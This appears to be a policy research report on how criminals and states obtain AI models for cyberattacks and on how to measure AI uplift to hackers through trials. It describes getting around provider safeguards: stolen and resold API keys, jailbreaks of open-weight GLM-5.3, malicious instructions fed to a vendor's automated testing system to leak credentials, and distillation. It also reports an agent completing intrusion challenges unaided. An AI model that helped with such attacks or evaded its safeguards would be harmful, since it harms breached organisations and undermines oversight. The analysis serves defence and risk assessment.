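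The drawback for the attacker is that the provider can examine requests, block them, ban the account and report what it finds to the authorities. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when an account seems to be resold or run from a country the company does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran.

Criminals, hacktivists and suspected state groups all use these services anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity by all three that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable, its strongest generally available model, or on its restricted Mythos models. But Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its newest safeguards work.

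Safeguards sometimes fail. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa, apparently not very skilled, who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research learned his name because he had edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. Over more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of ten policy violations. Uren argues that a provider can't tell authorised security testing from crime without knowing what the user intends, but he doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless.

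Public access can also end suddenly, so an assessment of access needs a date. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. By September, Anthropic was again describing Fable as generally accessible.

### Verified users and restricted releases

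Verified-user programmes are a response to the problem Uren describes. The developer checks who the customer is and what the work is for, then loosens the safeguards. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber in this way.

In a restricted release, only chosen partners can use the model or its most dangerous functions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Partners could use it only for defence, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, says that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI similarly restricts the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

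A low-resource criminal has no legitimate way to join a programme that limits a model to approved users. An OC3 group might bribe someone at an approved company or steal an approved login. A state could do the same or set up a front company. Some states may be able to get access legitimately, since a developer could approve an agency of its own government or of an ally. Assessors should therefore specify which states they mean when they ask whether states can use a restricted model.

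Attackers who misuse a model from inside a restricted programme risk being caught, because the developer knows each customer and has few of them to watch. Organisations that work with the developer are probably easier targets. Anthropic says groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so each new partner gives attackers another possible way in.

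### Open-weight models

Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company told the reporters Baptista and Chen that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It also argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies.

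Most of those protections stop working once people can download a model's weights. AISI explains that monitoring, request filters and bans all depend on the developer controlling access. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after it is downloaded, but someone who has the weights can often undo it easily. The testing firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but the finding is consistent with Irregular's and AISI's experience.

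What an open-weight model costs, and who can see the attacker using it, depends on where it runs:

- **On the developer's service.** GLM-5.2, the previous version, cost $1.40 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $4.40 per million output tokens, with monthly plans from $12.60, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. AISI estimated $46 for the simulated attack that cost $85 with Opus. Z.ai can see this use.
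- **On rented servers.** The attacker controls the software and can remove the refusals, but leaves a customer record with the hosting company.
- **On the attacker's own hardware.** No outside company sees the prompts. The blogger jyn puts the hardware for a small "flash" version of GLM at roughly $5,000 to $15,000. That exceeds RAND's budget for one OC1 operation, though the owner can reuse the machine for years.

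Small versions of models are useful to skilled attackers. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's testers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one in the Chrome browser, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. Those 20 minutes presumably came from an expert, so the price for a novice could be much higher.

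In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run models could change the criminal economy more than any restricted model. He thinks most criminal operations have no single bottleneck, and that a privately run agent could help with many tasks at once. A victim can still detect an intrusion that involved a privately run model, but no AI company can report that the attacker used its model.

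### How far open-weight models are behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the closed model that scores about the same as an open-weight one and comparing their release dates. The *Open-weight models* page from the research organisation Epoch AI gives an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI reports that the four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

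For cyber tasks alone, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months when it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that tested particular skills. On these, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore greater than the headline estimate suggests.

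AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. It lists several reasons for caution:

- It had few ranges, and they lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network.
- A model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may simply be bad at staying on a long task.
- The testers did not tune the open-weight models for the work, so they probably underestimated them slightly.
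- Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and the study can't show how soon open-weight models will match them.

The newest estimate of the lag is no shorter. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch, October 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch uses its own index, so its figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened since AISI's study. Lyptus Research, which also measured offensive cyber skills, found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

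Results on single benchmarks vary more. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 wrote 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview wrote 56. GLM-5.3 thus nearly matched Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. But The Decoder reports that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model stronger than GLM-5.2, to be far behind the leading US models on the same benchmark.

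Training may explain part of the difference. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and its ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended. A model can therefore catch up in exploit writing while still lagging in other parts of an intrusion. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, though this was the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model.

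Test scores may also reflect memorised code. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source software, and code it remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Still, a high score on familiar code may be a poor guide to how well a model would find flaws in a company's private software.

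### Stolen and resold accounts

Attackers who don't want an account in their own name can use someone else's. Software normally connects to a commercial model with an API key, a string of characters that the provider uses to identify and bill the account. Customers accidentally leave these keys in published code, mobile apps and websites, and criminals run automated searches for them. Other criminals steal keys with malware or during a break-in. Brokers sell the keys to resellers, who switch to a new key when one stops working.

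A thief can resell a stolen key or use it at the owner's expense, and attacks made with it look like a legitimate customer's activity. Anthropic found that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective, used one victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. A hacktivist used stolen keys for a month. The provider can still inspect the requests, but must first work out that they don't come from the account's owner. Resellers make this harder by mixing many customers' requests in one account. One suspicious account turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated people.

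An assessor can't assume that a criminal who pays a reseller for access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is using Claude. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another developer's model. Its software also installed a program that stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group then sold to other resellers.

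Stolen keys normally give access only to the models that the keys' owners can use. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, wanted access to more than those. The actor had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, through extortion or sale, for about 26 gigabytes of data taken from one victim.

GTG-50020 then fed malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated testing system, which exposed its stored credentials, including keys for several providers' models. The actor used these keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days with small variations on the same method. Its stated goal was to reach a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways, and all of them failed.

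This suggests that a capable criminal can get mainstream models at someone else's expense but may still be unable to reach a restricted one. However, it is a single case, reported by Anthropic, the company that kept the attacker out. Anthropic says nobody breached its systems and that all the stolen keys belonged to customers. It can't tell whether a similar attempt succeeded against another developer.

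### Domestic models, distillation and theft

A state with its own AI industry can ask a domestic company for a model, including an unreleased one. It can also have the model trained further for intrusion work. Few states have developers near the frontier, so this route matters most for the United States and China. Other states can download open-weight models or use foreign services.

A domestic service may offer less secrecy than its users expect. Anthropic says Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers, and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with China's military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Anthropic says DeepSeek also forwarded requests, including some involving a Russian government agency associated with the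 defence ministry. These users unknowingly showed their work to an American company, a risk that a state can rule out only by running the model on its own machines.

Companies can also copy part of a stronger model's ability by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation is a standard technique, but Anthropic says seven Chinese AI companies used it on Claude without permission. They reached Claude through proxy services that relied on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, which used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak.

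The distillation case closest to hacking involves Z.ai. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai built security puzzles from public vulnerability data and collected a leading American model's solutions to them. Z.ai first tried Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then chose another developer's top model, which it thought had weaker safeguards, and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

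Anthropic's research also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic is making serious allegations against competitors, and they don't show how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from copying rather than from Z.ai's own training.

Distillation requires fraudulent accounts in bulk, AI engineers and computing power for training, so it is an option for companies and states. But if a company publishes the resulting model's weights, any criminal can use the model too.

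Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the complete model, with no outside monitoring. Attackers below OC4 likely can't use some of the methods on RAND's list, although an OC3 insider might already have the access needed. The thief also needs enough hardware to run the model, and the stolen copy becomes outdated as the developer releases new models.

### Does restricting access mainly hold back criminals?

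The common argument that restricting a model mainly affects criminals, because states have many other ways to get capable models, is plausible for states that have a strong domestic developer or can steal weights, but less so for others. The Russian espionage group used Claude for everything from phishing to organising stolen data, which suggests it lacked an equally good and more private alternative. Chinese-speaking operators also used Claude to search for zero-days, even though Chinese models were available to them.

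These cases overrepresent states that depend on foreign services, because Anthropic can't observe an agency that runs its own model. They still show that tighter access would have hindered some state operators. Z.ai's experience with Fable also suggests that restrictions can affect well-resourced users. The company turned to a rival's model because of Fable's safeguards, though, so one developer's restrictions achieve much less if another sells a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

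Criminals can use stolen API keys and open-weight models. Restrictions therefore do little to keep either criminals or states from using models several months behind the frontier. They probably do keep most attackers of both kinds from using the newest models, though public evidence can't show how many elite state programmes are exceptions.

### Does open-weight progress make restriction pointless?

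Uren describes keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Fasano and colleagues, whose company restricted Mythos Preview, say that other models with similar exploit-building abilities now exist.

A lag of about half a year does mean that restricting any particular level of ability is temporary. But the frontier moves during those months, so attackers limited to open-weight models stay behind. Lyptus Research measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If that continues, a simple formula converts a lag of *L* months into a difference in task length:

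> Open-weight task length ÷ frontier task length = 2^(−*L*/5.7)

A lag of four months gives about 61%, and a lag of seven months about 43%. The formula assumes steady progress and doesn't measure how much damage an attacker can do with a shorter task. The older model may be enough for a criminal attacking an unpatched server, while an operator facing a strong defensive team may need the newer one.

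The lag also varies with the attacker's resources. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. An OC3 group that can rent servers gets a new ability when someone publishes the full weights. An OC1 criminal who wants to use that ability privately at home may have to wait longer for a small model that has it, although the extra wait can be short, judging by GLM-5.3-Flash.

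The delay helps defenders only if they use it to find flaws and get the fixes to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. An attacker at OC2 could afford that, and a defender who patches slowly would lose much of the head start that a restricted release was meant to give. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

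### Recording access by tier

The entries below are provisional judgements based on the evidence above. For a particular attacker, an assessor should replace them with named models, costs and dates, then fill in the last row with the model whose test results apply to that attacker.

| Kind of access | OC1–OC2 | OC3 | OC4–OC5 | Who can see the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service with safeguards | Yes, cheaply | Yes | Yes, sometimes through a proxy | Provider |
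| Verified-user programme | Only with a stolen or false identity | Possible through an insider or stolen login | Possible; open to some approved agencies | Provider, which knows the customer |
| Restricted release | Very unlikely | Unlikely; GTG-50020 failed | Depends on the state | Provider, which has few customers to watch |
| Open-weight model | Yes, hosted or in a small version | Yes, including full versions on rented servers | Yes, on own servers | Host, or nobody outside if run privately |
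| Stolen or resold account | Yes, but the model may not be the one advertised | Yes | Yes | Provider and reseller; the owner may notice the bill |
| Unreleased domestic model | No | Only if working for the state | Yes, if the state has a capable developer | State and developer |
| Distillation | No, except through published copies | Unlikely | Yes, through a domestic developer | Provider of the copied model |
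| Stolen weights | Very unlikely | Unlikely without an insider | Possible, most plausibly at OC5 | Nobody outside, once the thief has a copy |
| **Strongest usable model, state of its safeguards, cost and date** | *Fill in* | *Fill in* | *Fill in* | *Fill in* |

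## Measuring uplift to low-skilled attackers

Once an assessor knows which models a low-resource criminal can use, calculating uplift still requires two success rates, one with AI and one without. Nobody can observe both for the same person on the same task, because someone who has solved it once already knows the answer. Researchers therefore compare groups of similar people in a human uplift trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials in fields including biology and cybersecurity. The interviewees described problems that affect how far to trust trial results.

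### How a human uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers, give everyone the same tasks and randomly assign who may use AI. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups roughly equal in talent, experience and determination, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Comparisons without random assignment are weaker. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a competition in which AI-assisted teams completed more challenges than human-only teams, but teams had registered as one or the other, so the AI-assisted teams may already have been better hackers.

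Criminals don't volunteer for trials, so researchers use stand-ins such as students and professionals, who have different motives and don't risk prison. Researchers also sort participants into skill tiers to see who gains most, but skill is hard to measure. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) warns that self-reported skill can be unreliable and that rigorous skills tests take a lot of resources. Competition records are also becoming a less reliable measure. CyLab Security Academy (2026) found that recent newcomers to Carnegie Mellon University's student hacking competition arrived better prepared, while returning competitors improved at nearly half the rate of those who returned before AI tools were widespread. A good score may now partly reflect how well someone uses AI.

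Uplift also depends on a person's skill with AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected someone who had never used a chatbot to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial can account for this by training all participants beforehand or balancing the groups for experience with AI.

The tasks are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant has to break into a machine the researchers have prepared and find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves the attack worked. Scoring is easy, but each challenge covers only a few of the routes an attacker might take. If AI doesn't help with those, it may still help with others.

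The control group works without AI and serves as the counterfactual baseline. Some researchers give it only a web browser, while others add human experts or other software. Participants in this group may cheat by using AI, since a chatbot is much easier to get than the experimental drug in a medical trial. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, block websites or offer an amnesty afterwards to anyone who admits to cheating.

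The AI can also change during the trial. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed. If that happens partway through, early and late participants receive different treatments. Participants also know whether they have AI, so some of the measured gain may come from confidence rather than the model's advice.

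### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK's AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial on hackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results for 157 participants, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike much of the evidence on this subject, the study was not run by an AI developer.

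Participants had eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a complete operation in several steps. RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
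| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The gains in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced gains that large. The differences in speed were not significant either.

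A gain of 18 points may be too small to establish that AI helped the novices, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the two tiers were the same size, with about 39 novices in each group, and 20% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain. The 95% confidence interval for an 18-point gain would then extend roughly 20 points either way, from slightly below zero to 38 points. The 13-point gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, at about 30 points either way.

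Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps weaker performers most, narrowing the gap with stronger ones. It is plausible that novices gain more, but the trial is weak evidence for this and equally weak evidence that AI did not help novices at all.

The harder chains provide even less evidence about uplift. When almost everyone fails in both groups, a trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that helps but not enough to finish. A low success rate can also matter outside the laboratory, because a criminal can try many targets. If none of 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the true success rate could still have been almost 4%.

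The speed figures have a different weakness, because they compare only the people who finished. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, but that doesn't make the finishers in the two groups comparable. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average time, and the figure of 2.2 would understate how much AI sped up the stronger novices. A fairer comparison would include everyone and report what share of each group had finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

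For novices, AI helped most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping them similarly at every step. Such help does little for an attacker who gets stuck later, but it could still increase the number of people who try. The researchers advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers as well as patch known flaws.

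It is hard to show that AI didn't help with later steps, because AI also changes who reaches them. In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each group, 20 pass the first step without AI, and 10 of those pass the second. With AI, 50 pass the first step, and 25 of those pass the second. In both groups, half of the people who reach the second step pass it, so AI seems to make no difference there. But the 50 include about 30 people who would have failed the first step without AI, and they are probably weaker than the other 20. If they are weaker but pass the second step at the same rate, AI must have helped them there too.

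The trial also tested chatbots with their safeguards on, which affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal using an open-weight model without refusals would waste less time on follow-ups, though the model might be less capable.

### RAND's retest with an agent

The newest models in RAND's trial came out in August 2025, and models improved a great deal in the nine months before RAND published it in May 2026. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown almost fourfold in those nine months.

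In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, which lets a Claude model run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour. The fees for all the challenges came to less than $20, or about a fiftieth of RAND's $1,000 ceiling for an OC1 operation.

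The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process froze. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that both novices and technical participants failed to complete a few months earlier. They add that unskilled people can probably already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon, because the agent writes and runs the attack scripts they used to need from someone else.

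These conclusions go somewhat further than the test. RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves and knew that each challenge had a solution. A novice might not recognise a frozen process, might give up after a refusal or might never get the program running. RAND acknowledges that installation could put some people off, but expects this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can explain the process. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied a novice's use of an agent framework in capture-the-flag competitions, but a single case study can't establish a rate of uplift.

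In one case, an agent using one model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so the result understates the time and money a fresh attack would take. The case also suggests that if a company cleans up only part of a break-in, the next attacker's agent may find and use what is left, and investigators may struggle to work out who did what.

### Advice to a person and replacement of the person

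The two results don't contradict each other because RAND measured different things. In the trial, AI advised a person who had to carry out the attack. In the retest, the agent carried out the attack itself. With a chatbot, each step can fail in two ways:

> Chance of passing a step with a chatbot = chance that the advice is right × chance that the person asks for it and carries it out correctly

Suppose an attack has four steps, and at each step the model is right 95% of the time and a novice obtains and follows its advice 60% of the time. The novice then passes each step 57% of the time and completes the attack 11% of the time. An agent using the same model succeeds 81% of the time because it doesn't rely on a novice to obtain and follow the advice. These figures are invented and ignore retries, but they show how a large gap between novices and agents can arise even if the model stays the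 same.

| Attacker | Model right 95% of the time | Model right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a chatbot (follows advice 60% of the time) | 11% | 12% |
| Technical user with a chatbot (80% of the time) | 33% | 39% |
| Agent working alone | 81% | 96% |

In this example, a better model barely helps a novice using a chatbot, because the novice's own mistakes limit the result. Someone who tested only chatbots could see almost no change in uplift over a year of model improvements. The table also shows why skill matters less with an agent. The technical user does three times as well as the novice when both use a chatbot, but they get the same result when both let the agent do everything.

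How far AI can replace a novice depends on the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a way of producing a virus from its genetic material. The workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet, though the AI group seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. A software agent couldn't have taken over from these novices, because someone still had to handle the samples. Most of an intrusion happens on computers, so a disappointing result for chatbots is much weaker evidence about how much AI will help hackers than about how much it will help novices in a laboratory.

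Between RAND's two studies, the researchers changed the models, connected them to tools and took the participants' place themselves, so the studies can't show how much of the improvement came from replacing the participants. Separating these effects would take at least two more tests, one with the 2025 models as agents and one with novices using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

### What neither study covers

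RAND's challenges had no active defenders to notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need them, because agents may soon solve nearly every challenge that lacks them. They also point out that AI may help defenders, which a test of attack alone can't measure. Tests with defenders cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

RAND also didn't establish whether a novice with an agent could stay hidden, and other evidence on this is mixed. When AISI let agents attack a copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. But agents were conspicuous in the Carnegie Mellon competition. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes automated scans and floods of wrong answers at speeds no human could match, and the organisers disqualified some participants. An agent may therefore get past a small firm with basic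 alerts and still be obvious to anyone who looks at the logs. A novice probably wouldn't know which situation they were in.

A challenge also gives participants a deliberately vulnerable target, while a criminal has to choose a victim and collect the money. The young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies, but his logs showed no sign that he had profited, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

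Real operations can last for weeks. The attacker may have to keep access after a restart or a password change, remember what they have already tried, and wait for a good moment to act. An agent that finishes a challenge in an hour has not shown that it can do these things.

Some of these gaps make AI look less dangerous than it is. Real criminals can practise for months, buy tools and give up on a difficult target to try an easier one, whereas participants in a trial had eight hours and a fixed set of challenges. An assessor shouldn't simply lower RAND's success rates to allow for the missing realism, because adding some of it would raise them.

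### Designing the next trial

The next trial should use the same model throughout, so that a difference between groups doesn't come from one group having a better model. An open-weight model would work well because researchers could keep the same version for months and run it with and without its original safeguards. The results would also apply directly to criminals who download models.

| Group | What participants have | What the comparison shows |
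|---|---|---|
| No AI | Web search, public hacking tools and a stand-in for rented kits | The counterfactual baseline |
| Chatbot with safeguards | Advice, with some refusals | How much advice helps, compared with no AI |
| Chatbot without safeguards | The same advice without refusals | How much the safeguards hold back someone who needs advice |
| Agent with safeguards | The same model connected to tools | How much replacing the person's work adds to advice |
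| Agent without safeguards | The same agent without refusals | How much the safeguards hold back someone who delegates the attack |

Researchers should also run the agent many times with a fixed prompt and no participant. In biology, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet across eight sets of tasks, and also looked at experts and at the AI working alone. A similar design in cybersecurity could show whether novices improve the agent's work or make it worse.

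A trial with five groups needs about 480 novices, or 96 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 38%. Including a second skill tier would require more participants. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110. But if an agent raised success from 20% to 80%, about ten novices per group would be enough. Researchers with limited money could therefore put most participants in the chatbot groups, where the effect is probably smaller.

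The researchers should record success at every step, starting with whether the participant can install the agent and get it to accept the task. They should also start some participants, chosen at random, at later steps. For example, a participant might begin with a working login and only have to move to other machines. This avoids the problem in the earlier example, where the people who reached the second step in the two groups were not comparable. It also resembles real crime, since many criminals buy their initial access.

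Trials can also measure detection. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), human attackers worked in a simulated company network for two eight-hour days while the system logged intrusion alerts. Adding groups with AI access and live defenders to such a trial would show how many participants reached their goal before anyone stopped them. Testing persistence would take several weeks, with defenders changing passwords and restarting machines during that time.

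Once an agent does most of the work, the formula for uplift still applies, but the figure becomes harder to interpret. In another invented example, an agent working alone succeeds 85% of the time:

| Participant | Without AI | With the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 70% | 68 points |
| Technical participant | 10% | 84% | 74 points |

The technical participants gain more points, but the novices nearly catch up. The technical participants succeed five times as often as the novices without AI, but only 1.2 times as often with the agent. The novices also do 15 points worse than the agent would have done alone, perhaps because some can't install it and others interrupt it at the wrong moment. An assessor should report all three results, since the gain in points alone could suggest that the agent mainly helps people who already have skills.

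If agents reach nearly 100% on every challenge, success rates will stop being useful for comparing them. Researchers could then measure the strongest defenses a participant can breach, how much the attack costs, how many targets one person can handle and how many minutes of human attention each target takes.

Results from human trials will still go out of date, because each new model needs a new trial with newly recruited people. Running the agent alone is cheap enough to repeat for every release. If a trial shows that novices using the agent score 15 points lower than the agent alone, an assessor can use that difference as a rough correction for the next model until there is a new trial. The correction will probably shrink as agents get easier to install and need less supervision.

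A trial cannot ethically have participants extort real victims, so researchers have to use crime data to estimate how often a break-in leads to payment. Chainalysis estimated that 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025. If novices broke in 70% of the time and their victims paid at that rate, about 20% of attempts would earn money. Even this figure assumes novices can choose victims, threaten them and collect payment as well as an established gang can.

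## Why uplift to elite state operators is hard to measure

RAND could find 157 people for its trial because novices and people with some technical background are fairly easy to recruit. A matching trial for a state programme would need elite operators, and nobody appears to have published such a trial. That leaves no published test of the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion that these operators may get less immediate value from AI, or of the opposite view that they gain the most because they know what to ask for.

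### Few experts can take part

Current state operators can't show outsiders how their agency works, and secrecy rules usually still apply to those who have left. Researchers can study commercial professionals instead, but have to pay them well. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The study compared people against AI agents, rather than people with and without AI, but its results show how much skilled people differ.

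Lin and colleagues scored commercial testers' findings by difficulty and severity, and each person's total fell between 25 and 111. If scores in an uplift trial varied that much, researchers would need about 85 professionals per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in the average score, or about 15 per group for a 50% rise. People who have spent years inside foreign governments' networks are much harder to find than commercial testers.

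Researchers need fewer participants if each person does some tasks with AI and similar tasks without it, in random order. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes most of the effect of skill differences between participants. But the two sets of tasks have to be equally hard, and someone who learns a trick from the AI may use it later when working alone.

### Tasks that experts already solve

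A ceiling effect occurs when people do so well on a test without help that they have little room to improve. In Lin and colleagues' study, all ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability that gave them administrator-level or system-level access. If a test had measured only whether they could find such a vulnerability, AI could not have improved their scores.

A ceiling also increases the number of people a trial needs. A standard formula gives the size of each group:

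> People per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level).

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 96 |
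| 90% | 95% | 432 |
| 90% | 100% | 71 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 |

A common variant of the formula gives slightly larger groups, 99 and 435 for the first two rows. Either way, the 5-point gain needs about four and a half times as many people as the 18-point gain. Results near 90% vary less than results near 30%, which slightly reduces the number of people needed, but the formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small difference still takes many more people.

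Detecting the rise in an elite team's success rate from 90% to 95%, which halves its failures, would take 864 operators, close to the 1,000 people RAND allows for an entire OC5 operation. Paying them at Lin and colleagues' rate would cost about $1.7 million. A trial with 20 operators per group would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the gain, and readers could then mistake "no significant uplift" for evidence that AI doesn't help experts.

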